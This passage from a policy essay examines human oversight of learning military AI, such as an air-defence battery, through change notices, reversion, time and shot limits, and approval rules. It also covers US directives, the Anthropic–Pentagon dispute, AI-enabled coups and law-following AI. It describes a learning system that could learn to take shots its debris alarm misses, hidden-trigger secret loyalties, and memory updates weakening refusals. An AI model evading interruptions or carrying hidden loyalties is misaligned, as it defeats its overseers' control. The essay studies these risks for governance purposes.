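The easiest remedy is a change notice that tells the crew how the system now behaves. A battery that updates every hour would generate eight notices in an eight-hour shift, and if nearly all were trivial, the crew would soon stop reading them. The system should therefore issue a notice only when an update changes its effects, and the notice should describe the change in terms an officer can use. For example, "now fires at two kilometres; debris may reach houses" is far more useful than a version number.

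When crews must recognise a change under pressure, practising with it prepares them better than reading a notice. If each important change requires half a day in a simulator, one change a month takes up about 2.5% of a crew's working time, but two a week take up 20%. A force that cannot spare that much time would have to slow the system's learning, release changes in batches, or accept that some crews will supervise a system they have not practised with.

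Scheduled pauses in learning let people catch up. Engineers could stop the learning every Friday while the battery keeps running on its latest settings, and use the weekend to test it and brief the crew. The power station would stay defended, which it would not if the battery stopped firing. But the enemy may introduce new decoys on Friday night, and the battery could not learn to recognise them until the pause ended. Varying the day would make the pause harder to exploit, and the force could let an officer end it early after recording a reason.

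Reverting to a tested version is the quickest remedy when the crew does not understand what has gone wrong. The crew needs no retraining if it regularly practises with that version, but reverting discards any useful learning since then. For an AI agent, engineers must also restore the agent's notes from the same date, or the old model will keep acting on the newer version's conclusions. Someone must then decide when the newer version may return, because a crew that has had to revert once will have good reason to distrust it.

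Reversion depends on someone noticing a problem, and change notices depend on measuring the right things. A force that uses both should still test its crews by occasionally inserting a known fault during an exercise. If only eight of 20 crews notice the fault within ten minutes, the ministry has direct evidence that its human oversight is weak.

Software can watch other software at machine speed and alert a person, which helps most when the person is too slow to watch everything. But this is only a partial solution, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

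### Stopping a system out of contact

A stop order is useless if the weapon cannot receive it, and governments faced this problem with sea mines long before AI. A Hague convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Under a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, at most one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

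The same approach suits learning weapons because a timer works without interpreting the battlefield. It should be separate from the learning software so that no update can extend it. A small drone's battery, which may last less than an hour, already serves as a crude time limit. An underwater drone that can operate for weeks needs a time limit deliberately built in.

For fast weapons, a time limit can be too loose:

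most actions after losing contact = actions per minute × minutes allowed

A drone that can attack once every ten minutes could make three attacks in half an hour, but an air-defence battery that fires every five seconds could fire 120 missiles in ten minutes, if it had that many. The battery therefore needs a limit on the number of shots as well as a time limit, similar to the cap on engagements that Norway proposed at the United Nations.

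Designers also have to choose what happens when the limit runs out. A drone can fly home, land or disable its warhead, though landing may give the enemy its software. If the battery shut down, the power station would be exposed, so a better default might be for the battery to stop learning and return to the tested version when it loses contact. Commanders would then at least know which version was operating. But this default would also stop underwater drones from learning, and they are among the systems that most need to learn. A navy that lets such a drone go on learning should give it a shorter time limit or a narrower range of permitted actions.

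Interruptions can also change how a learning system behaves. If the battery scores points for intercepts and an officer pauses it whenever a debris alarm sounds, it loses points with each pause. It may learn to avoid shots that would drop wreckage on houses, which is what the officer wants, or to take shots that the alarm fails to detect. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that some reinforcement-learning methods can ignore the effect of interruptions on their rewards, and that engineers can modify others to do so. The battery would then have no incentive to evade the officer's pauses, but it would also learn nothing from them about the residents' safety, so someone would still have to write that into its objective or constraints.

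## Who may set and change the objectives and constraints?

A state has to decide who may write the residents' safety into the battery's objective before anyone does so. If the prime minister alone can change the penalty weight for wrongful engagements, one official controls the battery. If the cabinet and the defence ministry must agree to the change, the government controls it. If parliament has set a limit that no minister, including the prime minister, may exceed, and a court can enforce it, the battery is under constitutional control.

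These kinds of control can conflict. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were slow to carry out his orders, enough legislators got into the building to vote the decree down, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. More obedient troops would have increased Yoon's control over the army but weakened constitutional control over him.

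### What each actor can do

The United States divides authority over military AI roughly as follows.

| Actor | Can set | Can change | Can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | War aims and general AI policy | Earlier presidents' policies | Nearly anything, but with little time |
| Defence department | Approval rules, test standards, contract terms | Its own directives | Versions, logs and test data, if contracts provide them |
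| Commander | Missions, areas and firing rules, within orders | Those settings, and whether the system is on | What screens and reports show |
| Congress | Laws and budgets | Laws and budgets | Reports, hearings and secret briefings |
| Courts | Little in advance | Unlawful decisions, once someone sues | The evidence that the parties bring |
| Supplier | Training, built-in refusals, terms of sale | The next version, and the present one if it has access | Its own tests, but often not use in the field |

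The engineers who chose the battery's score belong in the bottom row. They influenced its objective most directly, although nobody had elected them or put them in command. A legislature has a much better claim to decide how far the state may endanger its own residents, but it passes budgets once a year, which is too slow for a battery that changed in a week. The legislature can realistically control the procedure by deciding who must approve a change, what they must measure and whom they must tell.

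American judges seldom rule on how the armed forces fight, but they are more willing to rule on how the government treats its contractors. That is why the main legal dispute so far over limits on military AI has been about purchasing.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The January 2023 revision kept the senior review and the standard of "appropriate" human judgement. It also added the department's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to advise the reviewers.

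American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard is flexible by design, according to Just Security. This flexibility is reasonable, but it leaves the department that wants a weapon to decide whether the weapon meets the standard. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, though the legal review must still take place.

Besides operator-supervised defences such as the battery, the directive exempts from senior review autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which includes some forms of electronic attack. This exemption could cover a jammer that learns to defeat enemy radars, even though jammers are the closest public example of learning in operation. The risk to bystanders is usually low, but if a jammer learned to disrupt a signal that airliners also use, its effects would be a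 matter for ministers.

The directive is department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump ordered such a rewrite on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new directive appears in the public record up to early December, so it is unknown whether an update would treat learning systems differently. Some of the answer may be secret, because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days.

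The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. Officials might have caught the change at the power station by monitoring outcomes, if they had counted falling wreckage as one. The memorandum does not define constraints separately or specify who should choose the objectives.

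The memorandum is much firmer about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, which they report to two of the president's advisers, but it does not require them to tell Congress.

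The rule on modification is sensible, because a supplier that secretly changed a missile battery's software would endanger any government. But it is unclear how the rule applies to a system that learns. If a company delivers a battery with a learning procedure and the battery later changes its own behaviour, the company has not modified it, and the government may not know about the change.

The document also replaced President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. It describes an unbroken chain of command and accountability that starts from the democratic process, but one president had cancelled another's rules by signing a new text. A limit meant to bind presidents therefore has to be in a law or the constitution. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, says that the new memorandum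 only pays lip service to constitutional rights.

### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly asked for information. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. A 2024 law requires yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also states as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress has not written the standard of human judgement for other weapons into law.

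Legislators would find out from reports on approvals that the battery had entered service, but probably not that it had since learned to fire at two kilometres. A useful report on learning systems would list each important change in their effects and who accepted it.

Congress also has power over military institutions. The president can create the planned Autonomous Warfare Command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. But the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Pete Hegseth wants may need legislation. Senators could use the confirmation hearing to ask who will approve software changes.

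### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the company and the government came into dispute. The terms of use for the military were looser than the public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model.

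In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that at a meeting on 4 December the company expected officials to call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.

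Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

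Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California gave it a first victory on 26 March, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the appeals judges, who weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of courts managing military technology during a war. MeriTalk reported that, in the meantime, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it in other work.

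Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law in her case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. It also rejected the retaliation claim. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges reasoned that Anthropic had advocated restrictions on the use of AI since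 its founding without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No settlement or further ruling had appeared in the public record by early December.

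In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Claude's behaviour could drift as Anthropic introduced new data, or that the company could alter the model in the middle of a war. Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model is frozen, that the company cannot reach it or shut it down, and that the only way to change it is to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design refusals into the model.

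A supplier with no power over the version in service can still have a great deal over the next one. The Pentagon could decline the next version, but it would have to keep using an older model while its rivals improved theirs. If a system learned in operation, the supplier would also continue to influence it after delivery through the learning procedure it had written, even if it never accessed the system again.

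### Elected leaders and private refusals

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued for the government in April that military authority belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic, and the company's terms might change with its management or investors. A company also knows little about a military operation. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, an officer facing an attack might have had to call a private company before using a tool the government had paid for.

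A company can, however, know things about its product that the buyer does not. A use may be lawful but beyond what a model can do reliably. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. He also offered to help move the department to another supplier. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy from whomever it liked, but objected to punishing Anthropic well beyond the loss of the contract.

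The two arguments are more compatible than the public quarrel made them seem. If a company openly refuses to sell for a certain purpose, ministers can still buy elsewhere, build their own system or ask the legislature to compel the company to sell. But no government should accept a company being able to disable or alter a weapon in service, because that gives the company a share in command of it. Anthropic mostly just refused to sell for certain purposes, although an arrangement for approving exceptions in real time would have moved it closer to sharing command.

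Even an open refusal can amount to a veto if no other supplier has a comparable model. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, which suggests that Anthropic's refusal took little authority away from the government. Punishing refusal severely has its own drawbacks. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Suppliers who fear such punishment may also keep quiet about faults that ministers need to know about.

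The phrase "all lawful uses" does not specify who decides what is lawful. The Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide, often in secret, and few of their opinions reach a judge. Allowing all lawful uses keeps a company from imposing its preferences on elected leaders, but it protects citizens from those leaders only if someone outside the Pentagon can challenge its interpretation of the law.

### Private competence and state control

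*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) explains why governments keep having such disputes. The most capable AI experts work for private companies. Supervising them closely gives a state more say over what they build and who else receives it, but hampers the independent expertise that produces better technology. Because a state cannot maximize both control and expertise, it is never satisfied for long and keeps changing its methods.

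Which method a state prefers depends, in their theory, on how fast technology is changing and how intense the rivalry between leading powers is.

| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | State and companies build capacity together | State builds its own capacity |
| **Strong technological change** | Voluntary codes and loose contracts | Strict rules, monitoring and penalties |

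Johansen and Kruck argue that the United States has used all four approaches over the past decades, starting with joint capacity-building, then loose regulation, then an attempt to build more capacity inside the state, and most recently strict rules. The events of 2026 fit the last approach well. Washington saw both rapid progress in AI and a serious rival in China, and it responded with a mandatory contract term and heavy penalties. The theory would also predict the resulting loss of capability. The Pentagon began removing a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite" days earlier. The June memorandum tries to limit such losses through purchases from several suppliers at once.

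The theory explains less about who controls the state. It uses "slips" to describe a company that develops or uses technology in ways the state did not want. If the president wants something Congress has forbidden, a supplier that complies fully with the president will help break the law.

A 2026 proposal for "decision sovereignty" would reduce the need to trust suppliers by having the state control a military system's versions, constraints and logs. For the battery, the ministry would hold a copy of every set of learned parameters and could restore any of them. Its own officials would enter the penalty weights and the caps. The ministry would also receive the logs, so it could investigate a change without the manufacturer's permission.

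This would address most of what the Pentagon reasonably feared from a supplier. But a file of parameters is of little use without people who can test it, and those people are the private experts Johansen and Kruck describe. If the battery updates itself every hour, the ministry would also accumulate 168 versions a week and need a way to tell which ones mattered. American practice has moved slightly in this direction. Since September, Pentagon teams that use AI to write software have had to record the models, versions and important datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That rule applies to how people build software and does not cover what a weapon learns later.

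Whoever within the state holds the system's versions, constraints and logs also gains power. If only the ministry can read the logs, it can hide its mistakes from parliament as easily as a company could hide its own from the ministry. Giving a second copy of the logs to an auditor who answers to parliament would reduce that danger, but it would also give spies another target.

### Obedience to a leader who breaks the law

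An AI system that follows its leader's instructions exactly may endanger the constitution. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone seizing power has always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who may refuse, delay or warn others. If AI systems could do their work, a small group or even one person might seize power without them.

They identify three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems openly loyal to that leader. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which later versions might inherit if the systems help design their successors. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking, and use it against the state.

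Secret loyalties are particularly hard to exclude from a system that learns. A loyalty could stay inactive until a particular order arrived, as with the hidden trigger in Jan Betley's experiment. Even if inspectors cleared the model when a ministry bought it, someone with access to its later training data could add a loyalty.

One objection is that human forces are a poor safeguard. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Soldiers carried out many of these attempts, and a machine that always obeyed the lawful government might have stopped some. Another objection is that current systems cannot replace an army. The battery can shoot down drones, but it cannot occupy a broadcasting station or arrest a judge, and people still have to load its missiles. Both objections have force, but the danger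 grows gradually as machines take over tasks that a person could have refused to do. If a state waits until machines can do everything, there may be nobody left to insist on a safeguard.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers and governments forbid the use of AI for coups, make systems refuse orders to assist in coups, search models for secret loyalties, and prevent any one person from directing a large share of a country's military AI. The last measure resembles rules that require two people to launch a nuclear missile.

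Suppose that three officials from different institutions must agree before the battery's limits can be loosened. If each would wrongly approve an unlawful change one time in five, independently of the others, all three would approve it in 0.8% of cases. But if each is unreachable 5% of the time, an urgent lawful change would stall about 14% of the time. Requiring only two of the three to approve would cut such delays to under 1% but raise the chance of approving an unlawful change to about 10%. This is Peter Feaver's "always/never dilemma" applied to settings instead of nuclear warheads. The figures depend on the officials judging independently, and a president who had appointed all three for their loyalty would meet little resistance.

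A state could let one official tighten a limit but require several to agree before loosening it. This suits a drone that hunts targets near civilians. It is riskier for air defence, because a single official could help an invader or a plotter by ordering the battery to hold fire, even briefly.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people they serve tell them not to. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". Fear of prison or disgust may lead a human henchman to hesitate, resign or leak documents, but an AI agent has neither motive. The paper argues that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and that the case for its proposal is strongest for agents that exercise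 government power.

The idea has a precedent in military law, since soldiers in many countries have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. An AI agent told to plan the arrest of opposition legislators would refuse, as a good staff officer would. The June memorandum allows for this, because it defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective".

People disagree about what the law requires, which makes it hard to design a machine that refuses unlawful orders. A machine that refused every legally doubtful order would be useless in a war, and an enemy could try to trigger refusals by making lawful targets look protected. Designers could limit refusals to clear violations and send doubtful cases to a lawyer, but a determined leader would then keep each step doubtful. Yoon, for example, cited his constitutional power to declare martial law when he sent troops to the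 assembly.

A leader may also control what the agent treats as law. If the agent defers to the defence department's lawyers, it will follow whatever opinion they sign. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it does a judge's job without having been appointed to it. A list written by the legislature would be better than either. It might forbid a few acts, such as using force against the legislature, the courts or people who are voting, unless a named body outside the executive confirms the order. The list would miss many abuses, but officials could test the agent for the ones it names.

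If a supplier decided by itself which orders its model should refuse, the state would face another dispute like the one with Anthropic. The appeals court held that a supplier's motives do not matter under the law it applied, so training a model to refuse unlawful orders could count as manipulation unless the government had agreed to it. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring such refusals in every model the armed forces buy. The companies would then be carrying out a public decision, and a defence secretary could not give up the requirement in contract negotiations.

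Shuai Shao's experiment with a coding agent's memory showed that learning can also weaken refusals. A legislature that relied on an AI's refusals would therefore need its own inspectors to test the version in service, including its stored notes, and to test it again after important updates. These tests would have to be unannounced, so that nobody could first load a version that refused more reliably.
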